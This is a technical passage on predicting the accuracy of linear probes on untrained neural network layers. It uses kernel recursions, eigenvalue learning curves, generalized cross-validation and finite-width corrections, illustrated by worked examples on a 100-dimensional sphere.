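In a language model, the inner product of two tokens' embeddings, divided by their dimension, replaces $x\cdot x'/d$ in the formula for $K^{(0)}$, and the rest of the recursion stays the same. Full reinitialization and block reinitialization differ in the embedding table used here.

With full reinitialization, the embeddings of different tokens are independent random vectors, which are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. If the input is a single token, every pair of distinct tokens has correlation 0 at the start, 0.318 after one ReLU layer and 0.494 after two. The correlation keeps rising with depth but remains the same for every pair, so a probe can memorize the labels of the tokens it was fitted on but makes the same prediction for every unseen token. With longer inputs, some pairs are more similar than others because they share tokens, and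 a probe can use these differences.

When a linear probe on a random network uses token identity to predict part of speech, its accuracy therefore depends on how the examples are split into training and test sets. If the test words don't appear in the training set, the network's kernel predicts chance accuracy on single tokens.

With trained embeddings, tokens with related meanings or grammatical roles tend to have similar vectors, so the starting kernel $K^{(0)}$ already contains contrasts that a probe can use on unseen tokens. The random layers then transform those contrasts as the correlation map describes. Embeddings also differ in length, so the calculation must track $K(x,x)$ for each token unless a normalization layer makes the lengths equal. For bias-free ReLU layers, the kernel is a function of the angle between two embeddings, multiplied by the product of their lengths.

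### Estimating the kernel without a formula

Many nonlinearities have no closed-form map. For these, Lee and colleagues build a lookup table by numerically computing the two-dimensional expectation once on a grid of variances and correlations. They then interpolate in the table for each pair of inputs at each layer. They scale all inputs to the same length, so they need only one variance per layer. This computation usually takes less time than solving the regression. Neural Tangents, an open-source Python library, automates the recursion for many standard architectures.

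Another option is to estimate the expectation by sampling. For a given pair of inputs, this means drawing many pairs $(u,v)$ from the normal distribution with the current covariance, averaging $\varphi(u)\varphi(v)$, and feeding the result into the next layer. In an attention layer, it would mean sampling the attention scores jointly for both sequences and averaging the products of the resulting attention weights.

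The simplest way to estimate the kernel is to build the network with very wide layers, draw random weights, run the inputs through it, and average the products of the activations over neurons. This requires no theory of the architecture, and the variance of the estimate shrinks as one over the width. For orthogonal inputs after one ReLU layer with He initialization, the scaled product for a single neuron has mean 0.318 and standard deviation 0.95, so a thousand neurons give a standard error of about 0.03, and a hundred thousand give 0.003. The contrasts in deep layers can be smaller than that, so a formula is preferable wherever one exists.

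Averaging over many draws of the weights reduces the noise further, but it doesn't remove the error due to finite width. Dunbar and Aaronson's expansion shows that the average covariance at width $N$ differs from the infinite-width value by an amount of order $1/N$, however many networks one draws. Estimating the infinite-width kernel therefore requires wide layers. A researcher can check whether the layers are wide enough by doubling the width and seeing whether the averaged kernel changes.

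## From the kernel to a predicted probe accuracy

The recursion gives a kernel value for any two inputs at the probed layer. Replacing the inner products of activations in the kernel ridge formula with these values gives the predictions of a ridge probe on a very wide untrained layer. The penalty on the kernel's scale, $\delta$, is the earlier penalty divided by the number of neurons. From here on, $\lambda$ stands for eigenvalues.

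A researcher who already has training and test examples can find the null accuracy without further theory by running this regression on the same split as the probe and counting the mistakes. But this gives the accuracy for only one property and one sample size. The theory of learning curves explains why that accuracy is high or low and predicts how it changes with $P$.

### Eigenfunctions and eigenvalues

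Take any pattern over the inputs, meaning a function that assigns a number to each input. Now replace its value at each input with an average over all inputs, weighted by their kernel similarity to that input. Most patterns change shape under this smoothing. An eigenfunction $\phi$ keeps its shape and only shrinks or grows by a factor $\lambda$, its eigenvalue:

$$\mathbb E_{x'}\big[k(x,x')\,\phi(x')\big]=\lambda\,\phi(x).$$

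We take the average over the input distribution, so the eigenfunctions depend on the data as well as the architecture. We scale each eigenfunction to have mean square 1.

The four-corner network has four eigenfunctions: the constant, the first coordinate, the second coordinate, and whether the two coordinates agree. Their eigenvalues are a quarter of the "signals" computed earlier, because those were sums over the four corners. After one random ReLU layer, the eigenvalues are 0.41 for the constant, 0.25 for each coordinate, and 0.09 for agreement.

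Eigenvalues matter because the probe's weights are penalized. The smaller a pattern's eigenvalue, the larger the weights a probe needs to express it, because the activations vary less along that pattern. Lavie and colleagues describe the same preference for strong features in polynomial regression, where the curve through the data with the smallest weights uses the strongest features first and the weak ones only to fit the residuals.

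Any property $f$ we might probe for is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions, $f=\sum_i v_i\phi_i$. The squared coefficient $v_i^2$ is the property's power in eigenfunction $i$. These powers add up to the property's mean square, which is its variance if the property has mean zero.

### The learning-curve formula

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the average error of kernel regression from the eigenvalues, the property's coefficients and the number of examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, reached an equivalent result with simpler algebra and put it in a form that is easier to read. First solve for the one positive number $\kappa$ that satisfies

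$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}=P .$$

The left side falls as $\kappa$ rises, so a few rounds of bisection are enough. The learnability of eigenfunction $i$ is then

$$L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},$$

and the expected squared error on new examples is

$$E=\frac{P}{P-\sum_iL_i^2}\left(\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2+\varepsilon^2\right),$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of any noise in the labels. Dividing $E$ by the variance of the labels and subtracting the result from 1 gives $R^2$, the share of variance explained, which is the usual score for a regression probe.

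The number $\kappa$ works as a soft threshold. Regression almost completely recovers eigenfunctions with eigenvalues well above $\kappa$ and barely recovers those with eigenvalues well below it. More examples lower the threshold, and a larger penalty raises it.

With no penalty, the first equation reduces to $\sum_iL_i=P$. Simon and colleagues prove that this holds exactly for any set of $P$ examples, as long as the kernel matrix is invertible. Each example therefore adds one unit to the total learnability, which is divided among the eigenfunctions. A kernel that makes one property easier to decode must make others harder, so no random architecture can give a high null accuracy for every property at once.

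The fraction in front of the error formula is at least 1 and measures overfitting. It equals a probe's test error on pure noise of variance 1. It is largest when the units of learnability go entirely to the first $P$ eigenfunctions, and it falls when the probe spreads them over more eigenfunctions or loses some to the penalty.

The conservation law is a theorem, but Simon and colleagues call their derivation of the error formula nonrigorous because it replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones. Bordelon and colleagues also rely on approximations, though their two derivations, one adding examples one at a time and the other using statistical physics, give identical answers. Proofs exist for narrower settings. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) proves that in suitable high-dimensional problems, including uniform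 inputs on a sphere, regression on $P$ examples behaves like regression on unlimited data with a larger penalty. *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette, 2023) proves that Gaussian features give the right asymptotic error for ridge regression on one random layer, under bounds on the size of the activations.

Simon and colleagues also compared the predicted learnabilities and errors with the results of kernel regression on synthetic inputs and on two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found close agreement. They used the NTK, as Bordelon and colleagues mostly did, but the formula applies to any kernel, including the conjugate kernel.

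### A worked example in 100 dimensions

Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere in 100 dimensions, the network has one wide random ReLU layer without biases, and the probe has 1,000 examples and no explicit penalty. With He initialization the kernel is the correlation map $c(r)$ from the previous section, where $r$ is the cosine of the angle between two inputs. Its power series is

$$c(r)=\frac1\pi+\frac r2+\frac{r^2}{2\pi}+\dots$$

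On a sphere, the eigenfunctions of such a kernel are polynomials in the coordinates, and those of the same degree share an eigenvalue. Each term of the series divides its weight among the eigenfunctions of its degree.

- The constant is one pattern, with an eigenvalue of about 0.32.
- There are 100 linear patterns, one per coordinate. They share a weight of 0.5, so each has an eigenvalue of 0.005.
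- There are 5,049 quadratic patterns, such as the product of two coordinates. They share a weight of about 0.158, so each has an eigenvalue of about $3.1\times10^{-5}$.
- The remaining terms have a total weight of about 0.0225, spread over more than four million patterns.

The last group is too weak to learn, but it still affects the probe. For an eigenvalue far below $\kappa$, the learnability is nearly $\lambda_i/\kappa$, so the whole group adds $0.0225/\kappa$ to the equation, the same term that a ridge penalty of 0.0225 would add. A probe on this layer therefore behaves as if it had a small penalty, even though the researcher set none.

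The equation for $\kappa$ becomes

$$1+\frac{100\times0.005}{0.005+\kappa}+\frac{5049\times3.1\times10^{-5}}{3.1\times10^{-5}+\kappa}+\frac{0.0225}{\kappa}=1000,$$

which gives $\kappa\approx1.7\times10^{-4}$. The learnability is about 0.97 for a linear pattern and 0.15 for a quadratic one. Of the 1,000 units, the constant takes 1, the linear patterns take 97, the quadratic ones 772, and the other 130 go to the higher terms. The quadratic patterns take most of the budget, but there are so many of them that each gets very little.

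The squared learnabilities add up to about 212, so the overfitting factor is $1000/788\approx1.27$. For a linear property, the error is $1.27\times0.033^2$, or about 0.1% of the property's variance. For a quadratic property, it is $1.27\times0.847^2$, or about 91%. A regression probe on the same untrained layer would therefore have an $R^2$ above 0.99 for the linear property and 0.09 for the quadratic one.

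The same calculation at other sample sizes gives the whole learning curve.

| Examples | $\kappa$ | Learnability, linear | Learnability, quadratic | Error, linear | Error, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4.1\times10^{-3}$ | 0.55 | 0.008 | 29% | 144% |
| 1,000 | $1.7\times10^{-4}$ | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 5,000 | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.997 | 0.67 | 0.002% | 20% |
| 10,000 | $4.1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.0001% | 2% |

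Bordelon and colleagues show that regression learns in these stages in general when the inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere. If the number of examples grows as the dimension to the power $\ell$, regression learns the patterns of degree below $\ell$, partly learns those of degree $\ell$, and does not yet learn those of higher degree. In their simulations, the error for each degree began to fall when the sample size reached the number of patterns of that degree.

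The error of 144% is higher than the 100% from always predicting zero because the probe overfits. With 100 examples, it fits the quadratic property with a mixture of constant and linear patterns. Simon and colleagues show that for eigenfunctions with small enough eigenvalues, the error rises from the first examples. A heavy penalty would reduce the error to about 100%, but no lower.

The predicted error is even higher for cubic properties. Apart from the term $r/2$, the series for a single bias-free ReLU layer contains only even powers, so a purely cubic pattern has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Its predicted error at 1,000 examples is 127% of its variance, and no number of examples would bring it below 100%. Adding biases or a second random layer restores the missing odd powers, but with small weights.

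### The null is a separate number for each property

An untrained network's null score varies by property. A linear probe on one random layer might explain 99% of the variance in one property and 9% in another. The score depends on the property's alignment with the kernel, which is how much of the property's power lies in eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. Subtracting a fixed amount from every probe score, such as ten points, would therefore correct too little for some properties and too much for others.

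The kernel's eigenvalues alone are not enough to predict the probe's score. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this on ResNets, a family of convolutional image networks with residual connections. It used the NTK at finite width, but the point holds for any kernel. One of the kernels came from a randomly initialized ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Across sample sizes and penalties, an estimate based on eigenvalues alone had a correlation of 0.08 with the actual test error, even though its two free parameters had been tuned to fit that error. An estimate based on the size of the weights had a correlation of −0.58, so it tended to fall as the error rose.

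In Wei and colleagues' data, alignment also accounts for the advantage of trained networks. The labels lined up much better with the leading eigenfunctions of pretrained kernels than with those of random ones. The eigenvalues of the pretrained kernels fell more slowly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if pretraining helped by compressing the data into a few dimensions.

The error fell faster with more data for pretrained networks than for random ones. They fitted the error of well-tuned ridge regression to a power law $P^{-a}$, where $P$ is the number of examples. On CIFAR-10, the exponent $a$ was 0.059 for the random ResNet-18 and 0.162 for the pretrained one, so doubling the number of examples cut the error by 4% and 11%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same doubling cut the error by only 1% for a random ResNet-34 and by 8% for a pretrained one. The gap between a trained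 network and its null can therefore widen as the probe gets more examples, so a comparison at a single sample size may mislead. The gap can also narrow, as in the 100-dimension example, where a trained network that represented the quadratic property perfectly would beat the null by 91 points of $R^2$ at 1,000 examples and by only 2 at 10,000.

Some properties are out of reach for the kernel of any random fully connected network. Simon and colleagues consider the parity of $d$ inputs of ±1, with $d$ odd, and any kernel that doesn't change when the inputs rotate, which includes the kernels of fully connected random networks of every depth. With $P$ training examples, the fractions of each eigenfunction that the kernel learns sum to at most $P$. Parity has the smallest eigenvalue in a group of $2^{d-1}$ eigenfunctions, so the kernel learns at most $P/2^{d-1}$ of it, and the squared error is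 at least $(1-P/2^{d-1})^2$. For 21 inputs and 100,000 examples, that is 82% of the variance. If a probe reads such a parity out of a trained fully connected network with high accuracy, the random kernel is not a plausible explanation.

### Applying the formula to real data

Nobody knows the input distribution for photographs or sentences, so we can't write down the eigenfunctions. Bordelon and colleagues instead treat a large sample as if it were the whole distribution.

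1. Take $M$ examples and compute the $M\times M$ matrix of kernel values between them (the Gram matrix).
2. Find its eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $s_i$. The kernel's eigenvalues are then $\lambda_i=s_i/M$.
3. Project the label vector onto each eigenvector. The coefficients are $v_i=u_i^\top y/\sqrt M$.
4. Put $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ into the learning-curve formula with the probe's own $P$ and $\delta$.

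They tried this on 8,000 MNIST digits with a three-layer NTK, and the predicted learning curve matched both kernel regression and a trained wide network. The third step is also useful by itself, because adding up $v_i^2$ from the largest eigenvalue downwards shows how much of the label's variance the kernel makes easy to learn, before anyone fits a probe.

The sample has to be much larger than $P$, for two reasons. First, the predicted error averages over all $M$ examples, including those the probe was fitted on, so it is too low when $P$ is a large part of $M$. Second, the small eigenvalues of a Gram matrix converge slowly to their true values, as Wei and colleagues found for several networks. On the sphere, for example, there are 5,049 quadratic patterns, but a sample of 2,000 inputs yields only 2,000 eigenvalues, which are too few to separate those patterns from each other or from the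 higher terms.

Generalized cross-validation (GCV) avoids the problem. It is a formula from the 1970s that estimates test error from the fitted examples alone, without eigenfunctions or a larger sample. If $s_1,\dots,s_P$ are the eigenvalues of the fitted examples' own Gram matrix, then

$$\text{GCV}=\frac{\text{squared error on the fitted examples}}{\left(\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{\delta}{\delta+s_i}\right)^2}.$$

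The average in the denominator reflects how freely the probe could fit its examples. It is small for a flexible probe, so even a small training error gives a large estimated test error. With no penalty, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and the estimate is the limit as $\delta$ goes to zero.

GCV is also a version of the learning-curve formula. In the theory behind that formula, training error equals test error times $(\delta/(P\kappa))^2$. Wei and colleagues point out that the average in GCV's denominator approximates $\delta/(P\kappa)$, even when the sample's individual eigenvalues are far from the true ones. Dividing the training error by the square of this average therefore recovers the test error. They prove that GCV converges to the true error if the data obey a standard law for large random matrices. Their bound requires the penalty per example to stay away from zero as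 the sample grows, and lightly penalized probes don't meet this condition.

GCV worked well in their experiments even with light penalties. For the random ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, where the estimate from eigenvalues had failed, its estimates had a correlation of 0.996 with the true error. Across all five pairs of network and dataset, over 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both relative and absolute terms.

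For a null model, kernel regression on the probe's own split gives the most direct prediction of probe accuracy. GCV gives nearly the same prediction without a test set, and repeating it on subsets of the data traces a learning curve. The Gram-matrix recipe is the least precise, but it shows which part of the label a linear probe can read from the random layer.

### From squared error to accuracy

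Most probes are classifiers, and papers report their accuracy rather than their squared error. The two measures can differ a lot. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the probe predicts the sign of $\hat y(x)$, an output of 0.1 for a positive example is correct, although its squared error is 0.81.

Simon and colleagues also derive the mean and variance of the fitted coefficients over random training sets, and these are enough to estimate accuracy. The coefficient of eigenfunction $i$ has mean $L_iv_i$ and variance $EL_i^2/P$. The probe's output on a new input is therefore a shrunken version of the property,

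$$m(x)=\sum_iL_iv_i\phi_i(x),$$

plus a random error whose variance, averaged over inputs, is $s^2=E\sum_iL_i^2/P$. If this error is roughly normal, the probe classifies $x$ correctly with probability $F\big(y\,m(x)/s\big)$, where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over inputs gives the accuracy.

Take the sphere again, with 1,000 examples, and let the label be the sign of the first coordinate. This label is not a purely linear pattern, because it jumps at zero. A share of $2/\pi$, about 64%, of its variance lies in the linear pattern, and the rest lies in cubic and higher odd patterns, which the layer cannot express. That rest acts as label noise. The formula gives a squared error of 0.46, so $R^2$ is 0.54. On an input whose first coordinate is $z$ standard deviations from zero, the output is about $0.77z$ with a random error of 0.31, and the accuracy is

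$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{0.77}{0.31}\approx88\%.$$

The second label is whether the first two coordinates have the same sign, and only 41% of its variance is quadratic. The squared error is 1.12, so $R^2$ is negative and the probe's regression is worse than predicting the mean, but its accuracy is still 55%, which is better than chance.

| Probe on 1,000 examples | Sign of first coordinate | Whether first two signs agree |
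|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, no penalty | 92% | 50% |
| Random layer, no penalty | 88% | 55% |
| Random layer, penalty of 0.93 | 92% | 52% |

These are calculations from the theory, not measurements, but they show how much the penalty matters. The random layer lowers predicted accuracy on the linear label by four points, because the probe uses the quadratic patterns to overfit. A penalty of 0.93 recovers those points but lowers accuracy on the other label by about three. So a researcher should choose the penalty separately for each property and each layer.

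Without a penalty, more data can lower accuracy. At 10,000 examples, accuracy on the agreement label rises to 67%, but accuracy on the first label falls to 82%, because the probe has enough examples to fit noise with all 5,049 quadratic patterns. With a well-chosen penalty, accuracy on the first label would rise to about 97%.

Labels with several classes need one regression per class, with a target of 1 for members of the class and 0 for the rest. Bordelon and colleagues note that these regressions are independent problems with the same kernel, so the total error is the sum of the errors the formula gives for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Accuracy therefore depends on the differences between scores, and it is simpler to predict it by running kernel regression on the actual split than by using a formula.

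### Where logistic probes depart from the theory

Everything so far assumes squared loss. With logistic loss, the fitted function is not linear in the labels. We can't fit each eigenfunction separately and add up the results, so the learnabilities no longer have a simple meaning. Simon and colleagues cite work by Bruno Loureiro and others that extends the learning curves to any convex loss, though the equations are more complicated. Wei and colleagues leave the accuracy of logistic regression to future work.

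With a heavy penalty, the difference hardly matters. All the scores are then small, and for a small score $m$ in favour of the correct class the logistic loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-m})\approx\log2-\frac m2+\frac{m^2}8=\frac{(m-2)^2}{8}+\text{constant}.$$

This is squared loss with targets of ±2 instead of ±1. Doubling the targets doubles every score without changing its sign, so a heavily penalized logistic probe makes nearly the same classifications as a ridge probe with eight times the penalty.

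With a light penalty, probes trained with squared loss and logistic loss differ. Squared loss is the same for a positive example scored 3 as for one scored −1, because both scores are 2 away from the target of 1. Logistic loss gives almost no weight to examples far on the correct side of the boundary and most of its weight to examples near it. The gap between the probes should therefore be largest for properties that are easy to read from the layer, where many examples end up far from the boundary.

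If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are fitted examples, a linear readout can usually separate those examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite solution, because scaling up the separating weights always lowers the loss. The weights depend on when the optimizer stops, so the number of training steps acts as an implicit penalty on them. Two researchers with the same activations could report different null accuracies just because they trained for different numbers of steps.

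Switching to logistic loss is unlikely to make a probe accurate on a property that the kernel makes hard to learn. Mei and colleagues prove that, in their high-dimensional setting, no kernel machine achieves a lower squared error than ridge regression. Their result doesn't cover accuracy directly, but a penalized logistic probe's predictions depend on the inputs only through the same kernel values.

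A researcher has two good options. One is to fit a logistic regression to the computed kernel matrix, with the same penalty and split as the probe, and take its test accuracy as the null. The other is to use ridge classifiers for both the trained network and the null, so that the learning-curve formula and GCV apply to both. Comparing a logistic probe on the trained network with a ridge prediction for the untrained one would mix the effect of training with the effect of the loss.

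## Correcting the prediction for finite width

The predictions so far assume an infinitely wide layer, but many real layers have only a few hundred or a few thousand neurons. In a layer of $N$ neurons, the kernel entries scatter around their infinite-width values, the scatter builds up with depth, and the probe has only $N$ weights to fit.

### How much the kernel entries scatter

The standard deviation of a kernel entry shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. If a single neuron's product has a standard deviation of 1, the entry's is 0.036 at $N=768$, a common width for small language models, and 0.016 at $N=4{,}096$. A ReLU layer with He initialization comes close to these values for two orthogonal inputs, but when an input is paired with itself, the standard deviation of a single neuron's product is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$.

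These amounts can matter in deep layers. As calculated earlier, ten random ReLU layers shrink a difference of 0.5 between two correlations to 0.026, which is less than the scatter of a single entry at $N=768$. This comparison slightly overstates the problem, because two entries that involve the same input share part of their scatter, which cancels when we subtract one from the other.

Daniely states a bound on the width that a ReLU network needs, taken from his earlier work with Frostig and Singer. Scale the kernel so that every input has similarity 1 with itself. For any two inputs, the finite kernel is then within $\epsilon$ of the infinite-width one, with probability at least $1-p$, if

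$$N\ \ge\ C\,\frac{L^2\log(S/p)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $L$ is the depth, $C$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, and $S$ counts the blocks of neurons in the architecture. A fully connected network has one block per layer. A convolutional network has one per position, and $N$ is then the number of channels. Apart from the logarithm, halving the error or doubling the depth quadruples the number of neurons needed. Lowering the failure probability $p$ increases that number only slightly, because $p$ appears inside the logarithm. To cover all of the roughly 500,000 pairs among 1,000 examples at once, we divide $p$ by the number of pairs, which adds about 13 to the logarithm.

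The bound holds only for errors below a constant divided by $L$. Even at the largest error it allows, $N$ has to grow as $L^4$, which is about 20,000 for 12 layers before we multiply by the constants and the logarithm. We can therefore use the bound to see how the required width grows, but not to decide whether 768 neurons are enough. For smooth bounded nonlinearities such as tanh, the corresponding bound is far weaker, and each extra layer multiplies the width by at least four. Both bounds give sufficient widths, and much narrower networks may also be wide enough.

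Daniely also bounds the width at which a readout can match a given function in the kernel's function space. The bound grows as $M^4L^3/\epsilon^4$, where $M$ is the function's norm and $\epsilon$ is now the tolerated increase in loss. An eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has norm $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so the bound is much larger for patterns with small eigenvalues. In the 100-dimension example, a quadratic pattern's eigenvalue is about 160 times smaller than a linear one's, and the bound on $N$ is about 25,000 times larger. The learning curve below shows that the real difference in width is much smaller, though the quadratic pattern still needs more.

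### Scatter compounds with depth

For a ReLU network with He initialization and no biases, we can calculate exactly how the diagonal entries behave. Each layer multiplies an input's mean squared activation by the average of $N$ independent terms with mean 1 and variance 5. The factors from different layers are independent, so after $L$ layers the relative variance is

$$\left(1+\frac5N\right)^L-1\ \approx\ \frac{5L}{N}.$$

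With 768 neurons per layer, the standard deviation is 8% after one layer and 28% after twelve. With 4,096 neurons per layer, it is 3.5% after one layer and 20% after 32.

The part of this scatter that is a factor common to all inputs only changes the probe's effective penalty, and a normalization layer removes it. But the distances between inputs also scatter. For two similar inputs with correlation $r$, each layer multiplies their squared distance and their squared length by random factors that each have variance $5/N$ and have covariance $1/N$. The gap $1-r$ depends on the ratio of squared distance to squared length, so its relative variance grows by about $(5+5-2)/N=8/N$ per layer. After $L$ layers its relative standard deviation is about $\sqrt{8L/N}$, or 35% for twelve layers of 768 neurons and 25% for 32 layers of 4,096. This scatter affects what a probe can decode, and rescaling the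 activations doesn't remove it.

In both formulas the scatter depends on the ratio of depth to width. Hanin and Nica prove in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) that the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected ReLU network at initialization stays random, even at large width, unless this ratio goes to zero. The calculation above shows the same dependence for the conjugate kernel, which their theorem doesn't cover. Even a wide network can therefore be too deep for the infinite-width kernel to describe a single random initialization.

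The percentages apply to plain ReLU networks. A residual connection adds a layer's unchanged input to its random output, so scatter should build up more slowly in residual networks.

### The readout has only N directions

The predictions of a probe on $N$ neurons are weighted sums of $N$ functions, however many training examples $P$ there are, while the infinite-width kernel has no such limit. Mei and colleagues prove that when $N$ and $P$ are very different, the smaller one determines what ridge regression learns. If $P$ is much smaller, the probe learns the eigenfunctions that $P$ examples can support, exactly as it would on an infinitely wide layer, so adding neurons makes no difference. If $N$ is much smaller, the probe learns only the leading eigenfunctions that $N$ neurons can support, and adding examples doesn't help.

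Whether there are fewer neurons or fewer examples, the probe learns the top $m$ eigenfunctions if the smaller number is far above the sum of the remaining eigenvalues divided by $\lambda_m$, and far below the same sum divided by $\lambda_{m+1}$. In the 100-dimension example, the eigenvalues after the linear patterns add up to about 0.18. Dividing by the linear eigenvalue gives 36, and dividing by the quadratic one gives about 5,800. If the smaller number is 1,000, the probe should therefore learn the linear patterns and miss most of the quadratic ones.

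In the theorem, the numbers of examples and neurons are very different if, as both grow, one exceeds the other raised to a power above 1. Many probes don't come close to this. For example, a researcher might fit a probe to 5,000 examples on a layer of 4,096 neurons. Mei and colleagues note that when the two numbers are comparable, error can be higher than the kernel's.

Large image datasets are at the other extreme: ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, or 625 for each of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's final layer. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) studies random networks in this regime. It measures how well a kernel fits the data by its Bayes free energy, the negative log of the probability that the kernel's Gaussian process assigns to the labels. As examples per neuron increase and label noise approaches zero,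 the conjugate kernel's free energy grows without limit, while the NTK, which draws on every weight in the network, can still fit well. In the paper's trained networks, however, the conjugate kernel had the lower free energy. This suggests that a shortage of neurons is a greater handicap when their directions are random, though free energy is not a measure of probe accuracy.

### The learning curve for a finite layer

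Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, extend the infinite-width learning curve to one random layer of $N$ neurons. Their version has two thresholds, $\kappa$ and $\gamma$, which solve

$$P=\sum_iL_i+\frac\delta\kappa,\qquad N=\sum_iL_i+\frac{N\kappa}{\gamma},\qquad L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\gamma}.$$

Write $z=\sum_iL_i$ for the total learnability, which is the effective number of directions the probe learns, and $q=\sum_iL_i^2$. The second equation says that $\gamma=\kappa/(1-z/N)$. A finite layer therefore raises the threshold an eigenvalue has to clear, and the increase is negligible when $N$ is much larger than $z$. The expected squared error is

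$$E=\frac{\sum_i(1-L_i)\left(1-L_i\,\frac{N-z}{N-q}\right)v_i^2+\varepsilon^2}{1-\frac{q(N-2z)+z^2}{P(N-q)}}.$$

The total learnability is at most the smaller of $N$ and $P$, and equals it when there is no penalty. In that case the error formula simplifies a great deal. Let $U=\sum_i(1-L_i)v_i^2+\varepsilon^2$ be the part of the label that the probe leaves unlearned, and let $E_\infty$ be the error at infinite width. Then

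$$E=E_\infty+\frac{P}{N-P}\,U\quad(N>P),\qquad\qquad E=\frac{P}{P-N}\,U\quad(N<P).$$

With more neurons than examples, the learnabilities are the same as at infinite width, and the finite layer adds only an error term proportional to $U$. With fewer neurons than examples, the learnabilities add up to the number of neurons, $N$, instead of the number of examples, $P$.

Simon, Karkada and colleagues use the same kind of Gaussian approximation as the infinite-width formula, and they find that the result agrees closely with experiments on real data. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, prove a version of this result for finite $N$ and $P$. In typical cases, the relative difference between the formula and the actual error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt P+1/\sqrt N$. Their proof needs a positive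 penalty and an assumption about how the eigenfunctions fluctuate, and they acknowledge that many nonlinear settings violate this assumption. The asymptotic result of Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette holds for a fixed training set and a fixed test set, which suits probing because a researcher usually has only one split.

For a deeper network, we can hold the earlier layers fixed and apply the formula to the last one, because its neurons are then independent. The eigenvalues must come from the kernel those particular earlier layers produce, so they are again subject to the scatter that builds up with depth.

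### The error peak when N is close to P

Both simplified formulas diverge when $N=P$. The probe then has as many weights as examples, so exactly one set of weights fits every example. Some combinations of neurons barely vary across the examples, and the probe has to put enormous weights on them to fit the part of the label that the layer can't express. Those weights produce wildly wrong predictions on new inputs. With many more neurons than examples, many sets of weights fit and regression gives the smallest, while with many fewer, the probe can't fit every example and averages over them instead.

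This peak can easily affect a probing experiment. In the 100-dimension example, let the label be the sign of the first coordinate, and say a researcher compares untrained layers of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 neurons by fitting a probe to each with 1,000 examples and no penalty. If the probe's random error is roughly normal, the predicted accuracies are 76%, 56% and 77%. The 1,024-neuron layer looks much worse only because its width is close to the sample size. The same dip appears when the researcher keeps one layer and varies the number of examples.

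The peak can also make training look more effective than it was. The extra error is proportional to $U$, the unlearned part of the label, which is usually large for an untrained network. If training has made the property an exact weighted sum of the activations, $U$ is zero, and a probe with at least $N$ independent examples recovers the property perfectly even without a penalty on its weights. With a weak penalty near $N=P$, the peak would then inflate the null's error but leave the trained network's probe unaffected.

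A ridge penalty fixes the problem because it adds $\delta$ to every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, so directions with tiny eigenvalues no longer get enormous weights. Simon, Karkada and colleagues prove that, under their formula, the expected error with the best penalty always falls as neurons or examples increase, so there is no peak. In practice, one has to choose the penalty by validation rather than use a tiny fixed default. Validation only approximates the best value, and the candidates must include strong enough penalties.

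### The 100-dimension example at real widths

The table gives the predicted squared error, as a share of the property's variance, for a probe with 1,000 examples on one random ReLU layer. The best penalty is the one that minimizes the predicted error for that property and width.

| Neurons | Linear, no penalty | Linear, best penalty | Quadratic, no penalty | Quadratic, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
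| 200 | 28% | 27% | 122% | 100% |
| 768 | 20% | 7% | 382% | 100% |
| 1,000 | No limit | 5% | No limit | 100% |
| 2,000 | 3.5% | 2.5% | 176% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 118% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 101% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 92% | 92% |
| Infinite | 0.1% | 0.1% | 91% | 91% |

At 4,096 neurons, the infinite-width figure is off by only about one point for the linear property, but it is much less accurate for the quadratic property. A probe on an infinitely wide layer would explain 9% of the variance in the quadratic property, but a probe on 4,096 neurons can do no better than predict the mean, and one on 10,000 neurons explains only 2%.

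The extra error from finite width explains the difference. Without a penalty or label noise, keeping this extra error below one percentage point takes about 100 times as many neurons as examples if the probe learns almost none of the property. If the probe misses only 3% of the property, as it does for the linear property here, a little over four times as many is enough. The infinite-width prediction is therefore least reliable for properties that the kernel only partly learns, which probably include many of those researchers want to test.

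Finite width affects accuracy less than squared error. For the sign of the first coordinate, the predicted accuracy without a penalty is 69% at 768 neurons, 83% at 4,096 and 88% at infinite width. With the best penalty, it is 88%, 91% and 92%. Most of the loss at 768 neurons comes from the lack of a penalty, and tuning the penalty leaves accuracy four points below its infinite-width value.

After tuning, the infinite-width null overestimates how well the untrained network performs, at least on average and in squared error. A trained network that beats this null would therefore beat a null of its own width by even more. But training may still have helped a network that only matches the infinite-width null, because a random network of the same width might have done worse.

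### Choosing between the closed form and random draws

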